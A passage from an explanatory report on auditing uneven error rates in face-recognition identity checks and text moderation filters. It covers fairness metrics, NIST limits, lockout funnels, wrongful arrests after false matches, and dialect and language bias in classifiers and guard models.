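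- Difference = highest rate − lowest rate
- Worst-to-best ratio = highest rate ÷ lowest rate
- Worst-to-mean ratio = highest rate ÷ (e₁ × e₂ × … × e_K)^(1/K)
- Gini coefficient = K ÷ (K − 1) × (sum of |eᵢ − eⱼ| over all ordered pairs of groups) ÷ (2 × K² × average rate)
- Fairness Discrepancy Rate (FDR) = 1 − (α × difference in FMR + (1 − α) × difference in FNMR)
- GARBE = α × Gini coefficient of the FMRs + (1 − α) × Gini coefficient of the FNMRs

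The worst-to-mean ratio here uses the geometric mean, which multiplies the rates together and takes a root, though some auditors use the ordinary average. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is 0 when every group has the same error rate and 1 when one group has all the errors. The last two measures, the FDR and GARBE (the Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability), combine both kinds of error using a weight α between 0 and 1 that the auditor chooses. The ideal result is 1 for the FDR and 0 for GARBE.

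Suppose two systems each serve four groups of equal size. System 1 has FNMRs of 0.5%, 1%, 1% and 4%, and System 2 has FNMRs of 10%, 12%, 12% and 16%. For simplicity, assume that neither system has a gap in FMR, and set α to 0.5.

| Measure | System 1 | System 2 | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 3.5 points | 6 points | System 2 |
| Worst-to-best ratio | 8 | 1.6 | System 1 |
| Worst-to-mean ratio | 3.36 | 1.30 | System 1 |
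| Gini coefficient | 0.54 | 0.12 | System 1 |
| FDR | 0.9825 | 0.97 | System 2 |
| GARBE | 0.27 | 0.06 | System 1 |
| Worst group's FNMR | 4% | 16% | System 2 |

System 2 scores better on four of the six summary measures, but nobody has a reason to prefer it. Even its best-served group faces a 10% rejection rate, compared with 4% for System 1's worst-served group. The relative measures correctly show that System 1's errors are distributed less evenly, but they don't show how many errors each system makes.

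Differences have the opposite weakness, which matters most for false matches. The gap between the Polish and Ghanaian FMRs in Grother's slides is a factor of 15, but only 0.06 percentage points. With α at 0.5, it would lower the FDR by just 0.0003, while a one-point gap in FNMR would lower it by 0.005. An auditor who relied on the FDR would barely notice the gap in false matches. By contrast, the Gini coefficient for the same two FMRs is 0.88, close to its maximum.

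Ratios are hard to use when errors are rare. If the best group has no errors in the test, the worst-to-best ratio is infinite, and the geometric mean is zero. Öztürk and colleagues had this problem when they set thresholds for an FMR of 0.1%. In one of their datasets, three of the four ethnic groups had only 670 to 800 comparisons each, so a group could easily have no false matches by chance.

The benchmark also includes a real counterpart to System 2. On the Racial Faces in the Wild dataset, the model Ovis1.5 had the lowest Gini coefficient for false matches, 0.02, but its equal error rate was 49%. That is close to guessing at random, which is equally unreliable for every group. FaceLLM-8B was the most accurate model on that dataset, with an equal error rate of 29%, but its Gini coefficient was 0.29.

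In the benchmark, the group with the highest equal error rate varied by dataset and model. African faces had the highest rate for all eight models with usable scores on Racial Faces in the Wild, but white faces had the highest for five of the eight on the other dataset. The datasets are hard to compare because Racial Faces in the Wild deliberately pairs different people who look alike. None of the models was accurate enough for practical use, and the largest had only about 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about bigger models.

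The ISO (2024) international standard for measuring demographic differences includes the worst-to-mean ratio and the Gini coefficient. System 2 scores better on both, so an auditor who reports them should put every group's error rates beside them, starting with the worst-served group's.

### What NIST's rules require

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* avoid part of this problem by limiting both the error rate and the gap. The limits for opening an account differ from those for logging in.

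| | Opening an account | Logging in |
|---|---|---|
| FMR | 1 in 10,000 or better | 1 in 10,000 or better for every group |
| FNMR | 1 in 100 or better | Below 5%, as a recommendation |
| Limit on the gap | No group more than 25% worse than the overall population | None |
| Categories named | Sex, age, skin tone | Sex, skin tone |
| Threshold | One, fixed | One, fixed |

People sometimes mix up the two sets of rules. The FNMR limit for identity proofing, the step of opening an account, is 1%, but Marshalkin, for example, gives it as 5%.

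A bad product could easily meet the 25% limit. System 2 only just fails it, because its worst group's rate of 16% is 28% above its average of 12.5%. If that group's rate were 15%, System 2 would pass, and only the separate 1% limit would keep it off the market.

The 25% limit is very strict for false matches. If scores follow a bell curve and the threshold is four standard deviations above the middle, a shift of about a twentieth of a standard deviation raises a group's FMR by 25%. The measured gaps are far larger. Raising the threshold doesn't help meet this limit, because it tends to increase the ratio between groups, as in the bell-curve example. It can help meet the login rule, because an operator can raise the threshold until the worst-served group's FMR reaches 1 in 10,000, though this also increases false rejections for everybody.

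Both sets of rules have a serious gap because neither names race or region of birth as a category to test. The algorithm in Grother's slides ran at a threshold meant to give an overall FMR of about 1 in 33,000, well within the limit, but its rates for young men from Ghana and Vietnam were more than six times the limit. A test by skin tone might catch the Ghanaian result but could easily miss the Vietnamese one.

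The rules also cover some steps better than others. NIST requires liveness checks to accept less than 7% of attacks but sets no limit on how often they may reject genuine users. It allows a false hit in up to 1 in 1,000 searches for duplicate accounts, and a person must review a hit before a service can refuse anyone because of it. For logins, services must always offer an alternative to biometrics, which makes the looser FNMR limit easier to defend.

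### When violations are more common in one group

Fairness could reasonably mean that harmless messages from every group face the same risk of being flagged, or that a flag is equally likely to be correct whoever wrote the message. If real violations are more common in one group than in another, an imperfect check generally can't satisfy both definitions, so even an auditor with perfect data has to choose between them.

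Suppose two groups each send 10,000 messages through a text filter. In group A, 5% of the messages are harmful, and in group B, 1% are. The filter catches 90% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 500 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 450 | 90 |
| Harmless messages | 9,500 | 9,900 |
| Wrong flags | 190 | 198 |
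| Share of flags that are correct | 70% | 31% |

The filter has identical error rates for the two groups, but more than two-thirds of its flags on group B are wrong. To make flags on group B as trustworthy as those on group A while still catching 90% of harmful messages, the filter could wrongly flag only 38 of group B's harmless messages, or 0.4%. Harmless messages from group A would then be five times as likely to be flagged as those from group B.

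Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that this follows from the definitions. Let p be the share of messages that are harmful, d the share of harmful messages that the filter catches, and s the share of flags that are correct. The false rejection rate must then be:

false rejection rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − s) ÷ s × d

If d and s are the same for two groups but p is not, their false rejection rates must differ, unless every flag is correct or the filter catches nothing. Chouldechova was writing about software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for risk scores that mean the same probability in every group. Unless prediction is perfect or the groups have the same underlying rate, the groups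 must differ in their average score among people who turn out positive, among people who turn out negative, or both.

The theorem doesn't justify every gap. A filter may wrongly flag one group more often because it handles that group's language badly, and fixing that could make the filter better by both standards. The conflict also shrinks as the filter improves. If the filter in the example wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless messages, 98% of flags on group A and 90% of flags on group B would be correct. The estimated violation rates may also be wrong, because they come from labels. Annotators who misread one group's dialect would make its violations look more common than they are.

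The false rejection rate is the better measure for comparing who gets wrongly rejected, because it describes the risk to a person who has done nothing wrong. The share of flags that are correct matters more to whoever decides what happens after a flag. In the example, if a platform suspended every flagged account, about 30% of the suspensions in group A and 69% in group B would be wrong, even though its filter had passed a test for equal error rates.

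## Following a wrong rejection to its cost for the person

A wrong flag can delay someone by a minute or make them lose their account, but both count the same in an error rate. The burden of a false rejection is the harm to the person, such as lost time, forced disclosure, lost access or worse. To measure it, an auditor has to track what happens to people after the first flag.

### From the first flag to the final denial

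Someone whom a check wrongly rejects can usually try again. If that fails, the service may ask for more documents, send the case to a human reviewer or offer an appeal. In the end the person either gets in or gets a final denial. At each step, the auditor should record how many legitimate people reach it, how many go through with it, how many succeed, how long it takes and what it makes them disclose. The share who never get in is then:

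share locked out = share flagged × share who fail the retry × share who fail the next step × …

Each share counts only the people who reached that step, and anyone who gives up counts as failing.

Suppose a service offers one retry and nothing else:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate users | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrongly flagged at first | 500 (5%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| Success rate of retries | 80% | 50% |
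| Still locked out | 100 (1%) | 500 (5%) |

Group B fails the first attempt at twice the other group's rate and loses access at five times its rate, although the gap in percentage points shrinks from five to four. Anthropic's help page for Claude's ID check says that a better-lit photo or another ID resolves most failures. That would also be true here, where retries resolve 60% of failures overall, even though they resolve only half of those in group B.

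Retries tend to widen the ratio even when nobody is especially likely to fail again. If attempts were independent and each group's risk stayed the same, 95% of group A's retries and 90% of group B's would succeed. That would leave 0.25% of group A and 1% of group B locked out, widening the gap from twofold to fourfold.

A later step can close the gap in final denials and still leave an unequal burden, which a report on final denials alone would not show. Suppose a human reviewer takes three days and clears 60% of the people left in group A and 92% of those left in group B. Both groups end with 0.4% locked out, but 5% of group B had to wait three days, compared with 1% of group A.

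Operators can also make appeals look more effective than they are by counting only the people who appeal. If a service wrongly rejects 1,000 people and 90 of the 100 who appeal win, the success rate is 90%, but 910 people are still locked out. Some may not know they can appeal. Others may be unable to because the appeal requires a check they can't pass. For example, ChatGPT offers a selfie check to adults it has misclassified as minors.

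### People who fail every time

Whether a retry helps depends on why the first attempt failed. A 5% rejection rate could mean that everyone has a 5% risk at each login. Over 20 logins, about 64% of people would then be inconvenienced by at least one failure, but only one person in 400 would fail both of the first two attempts. The same rate could also mean that one person in 20 fails every time and is shut out completely, while nobody else ever fails.

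Most checks probably fall somewhere in between. If p is the rejection rate and ρ is the correlation between two attempts by the same person, then:

chance that someone who has just failed will fail again = p + ρ × (1 − p)

With a 5% rejection rate, that chance is 5% if ρ is 0, 24% if ρ is 0.2, and 100% if ρ is 1. In the example with two groups, the retry results imply a ρ of about 0.16 for group A and 0.44 for group B, so group B's failures are more persistent as well as more common.

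An auditor can ask each person to try several times and report how many people never fail, sometimes fail and always fail. The attempts should take place on different days and in different rooms. Otherwise, failures caused by a dim room will look like a lasting property of the person.

In *Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves*, Doddington, Liggett and colleagues (1998) looked for persistent failure in a NIST test of software that recognises people by voice. They called speakers who were easy to recognise "sheep" and those who were hard to recognise "goats". To rule out some other causes, they used only women's telephone recordings made with one type of microphone. Among the 39 women with at least five test recordings, average scores differed by more than chance could easily explain. The quarter who were hardest to recognise accounted for 75% of the false rejections.

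The evidence that speakers differ is stronger than the evidence for the 75% figure. The data contained only 535 same-speaker trials, and the threshold gave a false rejection rate of 1%, so the figure rests on about five errors at most. The team also ranked the speakers and counted the errors using the same recordings, which makes errors look more concentrated than they would in a fresh test. Doddington and colleagues thought it more likely that speakers vary along a continuum than that goats are a distinct class, and noted that some differences might come from people's phones.

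Someone whom one bank's software always rejects can open an account at another bank, unless that bank's software rejects the same people. Suppose five services each reject 10% of legitimate users. If their errors are unrelated, one person in 100,000 gets rejected by all five. If they all reject the same people, one person in ten does. Auditing each service separately would give identical results in both cases.

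*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared commercial systems on 11 datasets of text, images and speech, and found that some people got the wrong result from every available system. When one system improved, it mostly helped people whom another system already classified correctly. These systems weren't identity checks, so the study shows that shared failures happen but doesn't measure how common they are at logins.

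The GSA study of remote identity checks could help show whether the same people are wrongly rejected by every product, because each participant used all five. If the products' errors were unrelated, multiplying their false rejection rates together would give the share of people who fail all five, which is less than one person among the 3,991 participants. If the actual number were several dozen, changing provider would be little help to the people who most need an alternative.

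### Blind people and government identity checks

Interviews can reveal costs that an error rate leaves out. For *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, researchers at Penn State interviewed 16 blind and low-vision people, most of whom had used government services such as Social Security, and analysed 219 Reddit posts. (Parts of the paper give the number of interviewees as 13.)

One participant had repeatedly tried to upload photos of her ID and could no longer see her benefit letters or notifications. The paper describes a lockout in which every photo failed an automated quality check, and the user had no access to an explanation and no other way to get in. Another participant had to leave the login page to get an emailed code. When she returned, she had to enter her details again, and the site sent a new code.

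Some people got through only by relying on others or giving up privacy. The kiosk at one Social Security office had no raised buttons or braille, so one woman needed a friend to help her use it and had to say her Social Security number aloud.

A man photographing his own ID steadies the camera as best he can, then uses text-recognition or AI software to check that he has captured the correct side. A test that recorded only whether people passed would not distinguish him from someone who passed with help. An auditor should therefore also ask whether people finished without help and who saw their personal details.

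The burden can also recur. One participant had to prove his identity again on calls and visits to the Social Security Administration, even after it had approved his case. A check that someone struggles to pass is a much smaller burden once a year than at every appointment.

The design of a check matters as much as its type. One participant could use Apple's Face ID without help because it guides the user with sound and vibration, but needed help from a sighted person with the face check from ID.me, an identity company that government agencies use. Another had once verified his identity by showing his documents to a person on a video call, which worked well, but he said companies almost never offer this option.

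The study can't show how often blind people fail these checks, or how much more often they fail than sighted people do. It had no sighted comparison group, and the researchers found the Reddit posts by searching for terms such as "social security fraud" and "social security delay", which favours bad experiences. They note that code loops and failed uploads affect sighted users too. A larger test could time the steps and record the burdens that the interviews identified.

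### How well human reviewers catch errors

Many services rely on human reviewers to correct the software's mistakes. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* tested how well people catch false matches. The researchers took pairs of different people whom four commercial algorithms had wrongly matched, and grouped them by the strictest threshold each pair passed. They showed 801 untrained volunteers 12 pairs each, nine of different people and three of the same person.

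The volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches from the loosest range of thresholds and 21% of those from the strictest. The share of errors they missed therefore more than doubled, while detection fell from 91.5% to 79%. The paper's discussion mistakenly says at one point that detection fell by more than half. Two strangers who can pass a very strict threshold tend to look alike to people as well as to software.

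A stricter threshold makes each match that reaches a reviewer harder to judge, but it is still far safer, so the difficulty of review is not a reason for an operator to loosen it. Among a million pairs of strangers, a threshold with a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 produces 1,000 wrong matches, and reviewers with these error rates would accept at least 85 of them. A threshold with a rate of 1 in 100,000 produces ten, and they would accept about two.

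The four algorithms had comparable accuracy, but reviewers accepted false matches from one nearly twice as often as from another. A buyer who plans to use human review should therefore test the reviewers and the software together.

The volunteers recognised only 67% of the same-person pairs, which is the more worrying result for appeals. If appeal reviewers did equally badly, a third of the people whom a face check had wrongly rejected would lose their appeals. In the two-group example, such a review would reduce the locked-out shares from 1% and 5% to about 0.3% and 1.7%, but the second group's share would still be five times the first's.

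The 67% may be too low for a real appeal. The researchers counted "I am not sure" as a judgement that the people were different, and showed three times as many different-person pairs as same-person pairs, which may have made the volunteers suspicious. They also chose same-person pairs with relatively low scores. But the 67% could also be too high, because all the photos were of good quality and the volunteers never saw the algorithm's decision, which real reviewers often see and may defer to.

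Human reviewers can also introduce disparities between groups. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* notes that people recognise faces of their own race more accurately than faces of other races. An auditor should therefore measure the success of human review separately for each group, as with any other step.

Review works best when the reviewer has new evidence. A reviewer who has only the dark selfie and worn ID photo that the software checked faces much the same problem. On a video call, the reviewer can ask the person to move the document or turn on a light.

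### When a false match leads to a confrontation

A wrong match in a watch-list search can bring a security guard or the police. The best-documented retail case is Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain that used face recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sued the company in 2023. Rite Aid settled but disagreed with the allegations, according to WHYY's *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years*.

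According to the FTC, the watch list held tens of thousands of images, many of poor quality, and the system produced thousands of false matches. Over five days, a single image triggered more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores. Most entries carried the instruction "Approach and Identify", which meant staff should ask the person to leave and call the police if they refused. The FTC says staff followed and searched customers, accused them in front of their families, and made some leave without their medicines.

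False matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas than in mainly white ones. The Federation of American Scientists adds that Rite Aid had chosen to use the system mostly in disproportionately non-white areas. That affects the burden separately from accuracy:

expected burden per person = number of checks × chance of a false rejection at each × average cost of a false rejection

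If a store scans people in one group three times as often as people in another, and the software is twice as likely to flag them wrongly in each scan, that group bears six times the burden, even if staff treat everyone alike after an alert. An audit of the software alone would find only the twofold difference in wrong flags.

Customers had little chance to correct a mistake because Rite Aid didn't tell them about the system. The company also failed to track false matches or keep accurate records of what followed an alert, so it couldn't have calculated the burden on customers. The settlement banned it for five years from using face recognition for security. If it uses a similar biometric system in future, it must notify people when it adds them to a database or acts against them, and answer complaints in writing.

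### Wrongful arrests

The harm is greatest when police treat a face recognition match as proof. ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) counts 15 people in the US whom police are known to have wrongly arrested after a false match. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine in March 2026, most of them Black. Both are minimum figures, because a case becomes known only if someone discovers that police used face recognition. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many searches police ran and how many of the resulting arrests were correct.

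In the known cases, the same kind of error has led to very different burdens. Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, spent 11 hours in detention. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after a search using a grainy picture of a hooded face, and needed two years to clear his name. Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, and lost her home because she couldn't pay her bills. US Marshals had arrested her at gunpoint while she was babysitting, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). Her lawsuit alleges that police had no evidence to corroborate the match, according to McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026).

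The harm from a wrongful arrest can continue after release. Robert Dillon, the man in the ACLU's Florida case, spent a night in jail, and prosecutors dropped the case within weeks. Good Morning America reports that he then needed nearly a year to get the arrest removed from his record. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) reports that another Florida man lost $45,000 and that a court order made him live apart from his daughter. A woman described in the ACLU of Georgia's *more than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* lost her job and was still recovering five years later. An auditor who stopped counting on the day of release would miss most of these harms.

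A private company's check can also lead to an arrest. Burt (2026), in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR*, describes the arrest of Jason Killinger after a casino's software matched his face. The casino's records might show one false alert, while the greater harm would appear only in police and court records.

Police often follow a match with a photo line-up, but this may not add independent evidence, because the witness and the software are both responding to the same resemblance. ACLU's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* explains that the software picks someone who looks like the suspect, so the witness sees one lookalike among people who resemble the suspect less. The ACLU represents Dillon, but its reasoning is sound regardless. An alibi or a phone record would be a better test, because it doesn't depend on what the person looks like.

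Written rules help only if officers follow them and the extra evidence is sound. New York's police treat a match as a lead that can't justify an arrest by itself. They still arrested Trevis Williams after the victim picked him from a line-up, although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had first described. Police in Florence, Kentucky, who arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, had a similar rule, according to his lawsuit. In November 2026 a federal judge let his case proceed and held that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026).

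### Comparing the check with its alternatives

Operators can reply that any alternative also has drawbacks, since a visit to an office takes longer than a selfie and a weaker check lets in more fraud. Both points are reasonable, but their strength depends on what happens to the people who fail the check.

Suppose a remote check takes ten minutes, and everyone who fails it must make a four-hour office visit. At the final lockout rates from the earlier example, group A would spend an average of about 12 minutes and group B about 22. Even a group in which half the people failed would average 130 minutes, compared with 240 if everyone had to visit. The gap between groups would still be worth fixing, but abolishing the check would leave both groups worse off on average.

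If the operator closes the office, the same check permanently excludes 5% of group B, who gain nothing from the time it saves everyone else. In a similar case in the US in 2025, the Social Security Administration announced that it would end phone identity checks for many services while it was also closing field offices. After protests, it exempted applications for disability benefits and Medicare from the requirement to appear in person. In 35 states, more than 10% of older people live over 45 miles from the nearest office, according to figures cited in *Essential, Yet Overlooked*.

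Fraud also harms the people strict checks exclude. One interviewee had a friend who lost a benefit payment after a fraudster changed her bank details. Several interviewees relied on phone calls as the easiest way to prove who they were, and cloned voices now make that less secure. The paper cites a Deloitte projection that AI-enabled fraud could cost the US $40 billion in 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. But total losses don't show how much fraud a particular check prevents. To find out, an operator would need to compare each group's fraud losses and lockouts with and without the check.

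Police can investigate a face recognition match before arresting anyone and still get the technology's benefits. New York's police made 2,878 arrests in five years after using it, and police in New Delhi used it to identify almost 3,000 missing children. In Dillon's case, police already knew that the suspect was a regular at the restaurant, while Dillon lived five hours away, and a search of licence-plate records had found no sign of his car nearby. According to the ACLU, they left all of this out of their warrant application.

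## Measuring uneven flags in classifiers that screen text

Auditing a text filter takes the same steps as auditing a face check, but good test material is harder to find because the messages must be clearly harmless yet difficult enough to show where the filter goes wrong.

### How a filter learns the wrong cue

A moderation classifier trained on messages that annotators have labelled picks up whatever features go with the "harmful" label, including some that have nothing to do with harm, such as a dialect's grammar or the name of a minority. If a slur appears mostly in abusive training examples, the classifier will give a high score to any message that contains it, including messages from people who have reclaimed the word and counter-speech, in which someone quotes abuse to object to it. The same reliance on familiar words also causes misses, because abuse that uses none of them gets a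 low score.

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) traced racial bias from a classifier's training labels to its errors. They used software to estimate which tweets in a popular training set of 25,000 were in African American English, and found a correlation of 0.42 between that dialect and the label "offensive". They then trained a classifier on the tweets. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, it wrongly called 46.3% of those in African American English offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English.

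The classifier's accuracy did not reveal this. It was 94.3% for African American English and 87.5% for white-aligned English, presumably because annotators had labeled so many of the African American English tweets "offensive" that a classifier could flag nearly all of them and usually match their labels.

The 46.3% may be too low, because the classifier's flag on a harmless tweet counts as correct if annotators wrongly labelled that tweet offensive. In a test by Sap and colleagues with 1,351 tweets, annotators judged that an African American English tweet could offend someone 42.5% of the time, but only 33.1% of the time when the instructions pointed out the tweet's dialect. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the same bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

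### One request in several dialects

Those classifiers are old, but some newer filters have similar gaps. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested filters that screen requests to image generators. It used a language model to rewrite 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful prompts from standard American English into five other dialects. The table gives results for the open-source filter NSFW-T and OpenAI's moderation service.

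| Dialect | NSFW-T: harmless flagged | NSFW-T: harmful missed | OpenAI: harmless flagged | OpenAI: harmful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 28.4% | 0.2% | 70.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 11.9% | 0.1% | 73.1% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 23.9% | 0.2% | 71.8% |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 21.3% | 25.9% | 0.3% | 71.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 30.6% | 0.2% | 70.2% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 26.8% | 0.2% | 74.6% |

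NSFW-T flagged more of both the harmful and the harmless text in African American English. This resembles the face-matching example in which one group's scores were all half a point higher. OpenAI's service had almost no false flags in any dialect, but it missed slightly more harmful text in most of them.

A filter might flag dialect text only because it is unusual. To test this, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard prompts until a separate model rated them as different from the originals as the dialect versions were. The typos changed NSFW-T's false-flag rate by less than half a percentage point, so the dialect features themselves must matter. But not every dialect was falsely flagged more often. Jamaican English had about half the false flags of standard English, a difference an auditor would miss by pooling the five dialects as "non-standard English".

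No native speakers wrote or checked the prompts. Another language model translated them back, and automatic scores suggested that the meaning was preserved, but this check can't show whether anyone would write this way.

Kim and colleagues also retrained a filter on different mixtures of dialects. When they trained it only on standard English, its false-flag rates for the other dialects differed from the standard English rate by an average of 11.5 points. When 1% of the training examples were in the other dialects, the average difference was 0.1 points. The difference would probably be harder to reduce for real speakers, because the same language model wrote the dialect examples used for both training and testing.

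### Pairs that share words but not a purpose

Besides dialect pairs, which change a message's wording but keep its meaning, auditors need pairs that change what the message does but keep most of its wording. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a widely used set of such pairs, matches "I hate immigrants" with "I love immigrants", for example, and hateful uses of a slur with reclaimed ones. A filter that relies on the slur will treat both uses alike and misclassify one of them.

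The researchers wrote templates and filled in the names of seven groups, so that each group appeared equally often. Five annotators checked every case, and at least four agreed with the intended label 99.4% of the time. Agreement was this high partly because the researchers left out material such as jokes, where people disagree about what is hateful.

All four systems that Sabadin and colleagues tested passed at least 98% of harmless swearing but wrongly flagged 60% to 82% of reclaimed slurs. They suggest that classifiers' training data contains plenty of harmless swearing but few slurs used in solidarity. If so, adding more examples from the communities that reclaim these slurs would help.

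*Lost in Moderation* (2025) reports similar problems in a 2024 test of five commercial services. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people in one dataset. Half of the statements were harmless, so at least 185 of the flags were wrong. The results also depended heavily on the test material. OpenAI's service wrongly flagged 5.6% of the harmless texts in a dataset built around subtle, machine-written hate, and 41.1% in one of short, explicit posts. A false-flag rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the messages tested.

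Some pairs of harmful and harmless messages have identical wording. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats", which a 13-year-old could receive from an adult stranger or from an older sibling planning a surprise present. No filter that sees only this message can tell the two cases apart. A filter would need to know who is writing and what came before, which means analysing more of people's private conversations. Sabadin and colleagues know of no public test set with such pairs for grooming, coercion or scams.

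### Five systems in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison across languages, using HateCheck and its successor for ten other languages. They tested a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier and three guard models (Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters, and PolyGuard with 7 billion).

The test for false flags used harmless messages that resemble hate, including counter-speech, swearing and statements such as "No [group] deserves to die". The test for misses used implicit hate (hateful messages without slurs, swearing or explicit insults), such as a statement that a group belongs in a zoo. Each cell gives the percentage of harmless messages flagged, then the percentage of implicit hate missed.

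| Language | Word list | Classifier | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7 / 60.7 | 51.8 / 42.1 | 41.3 / 15.0 | 26.2 / 8.6 | 60.7 / 0.7 |
| Mandarin | 41.5 / 54.3 | 61.8 / 18.6 | 40.0 / 27.9 | 23.0 / 24.3 | 61.2 / 5.7 |
| French | 21.1 / 73.6 | 41.9 / 54.3 | 42.0 / 25.0 | 30.3 / 12.1 | 63.0 / 5.0 |
| Polish | 13.6 / 85.0 | 40.7 / 45.7 | 43.5 / 42.1 | 31.1 / 18.6 | 63.9 / 2.9 |
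| Arabic | 4.3 / 100 | 43.9 / 51.7 | 43.4 / 49.7 | 28.7 / 63.4 | 69.0 / 15.9 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.0 / 100 | 57.7 / 18.6 | 22.7 / 72.1 | 19.9 / 77.1 | 56.7 / 40.0 |

The word list's errors depended on how many words it covered in each language. It flagged 52.7% of harmless English messages and 4.3% of harmless Arabic ones, but it missed all the implicit hate in Arabic.

The classifier's errors depended more on where its scores fell in each language. Its typical score for a harmless message was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, and it flagged anything at 0.5 or above. An operator could set a separate threshold for each language, which is easier than for faces because software can usually identify a message's language. But that would mostly replace false flags with missed hateful messages, because the classifier barely distinguished hateful messages from harmless ones in any language.

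The researchers measured that separation without choosing a threshold, by calculating the probability that a randomly chosen hateful message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They compared this with the accuracy of individual native speakers who had labelled the same messages, calculated separately for hateful and harmless messages and then averaged. The two measures are equivalent for yes-or-no answers.

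The systems scored reliably below the native-speaking annotators in 51 of the 55 pairings of system and language. In English, the classifier scored 0.52 and PolyGuard 0.87, while the annotators scored 0.99. The annotators' English score is unusually high because HateCheck dropped the cases that annotators disagreed on, but the systems also scored reliably lower in 46 of the 50 pairings in other languages.

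Three of the four exceptions were the guard models in French, where the bar was unusually low because the annotators themselves had called 55% of the supposedly harmless messages hateful. The fourth was PolyGuard in Dutch, which scored 0.85 against the annotators' 0.90.

The stronger guard models scored higher in most languages but improved little or not at all in the two they served worst, Arabic and Hindi. Across nine languages, the average score rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the large one. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54. Native speakers scored 0.86 and 0.92 on these messages, so higher scores were possible.

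These false-flag rates shouldn't be read as rates for ordinary messages, because the harmless cases were designed to be difficult and the guard models were built to screen requests to an AI system, not to moderate hate speech. *Bielik Guard* (2026) reports that multilingual guard models wrongly flagged 16–17% of Polish user prompts. That is well below the 31–64% for the three guard models on Polish look-alikes. The figure comes from the developers of a competing Polish filter, but human raters checked every flagged text against each model's own policy.

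Two of the three authors work for the moderation company Tuteliq. All three argue that filters should judge what a message does instead of how it is worded, and Tuteliq is developing this approach. Their results are good evidence that these five systems rely too much on wording. They didn't test a system that uses the approach they recommend, so the study can't show that it would work better.

### Why false flags alone can mislead

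If Sabadin and colleagues had reported only false flags, Hindi would have looked like the best-treated language for four of the five systems. The word list flagged none of the harmless Hindi messages because its Hindi entries are in Devanagari script, while the test messages were in Latin letters, as much informal Hindi online is. For the same reason, it couldn't have matched the hateful Hindi messages. All three guard models flagged fewer harmless messages and missed more hateful ones in Hindi than in any other language.

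The same thing can happen when comparing products. SiftNinja, one of the commercial systems in the HateCheck study, correctly passed 96% of negated hate, compared with 4% for Google's Perspective. But it caught only 8% of statements as plain as "I hate [group]". It had so few false flags because it flagged very little except slurs.

A classifier can both flag harmless messages and miss hateful ones in the same language. Sabadin and colleagues say that PolyGuard did this in Arabic, where it flagged 69.0% of harmless messages, the highest rate of any language, and missed 15.9% of the implicit hate. The evidence is convincing for the misses but weak for the false flags. The false-flag rates of the best and worst languages differed by 12.3 points, but chance alone would produce a gap of about 12.6, because comparing the extremes inflates the gap and many of the test messages came from the same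 templates.

### English, Ukrainian and mixed speech

Tuzhykov's audit of Tuteliq Detect, the company's own service, shows how easily an auditor could conclude too early that language affects the rate of false flags. The service wrongly flagged 1.3% of harmless English messages (95% interval 0.7–2.4%) and 4.3% of harmless messages originally written in Ukrainian (2.1–8.7%), but 0.8% of harmless messages translated from English into Ukrainian (0.1–4.6%). It also wrongly flagged one of about 170 harmless messages across four kinds of mixed or transliterated Ukrainian, including Surzhyk, a blend of Ukrainian and Russian.

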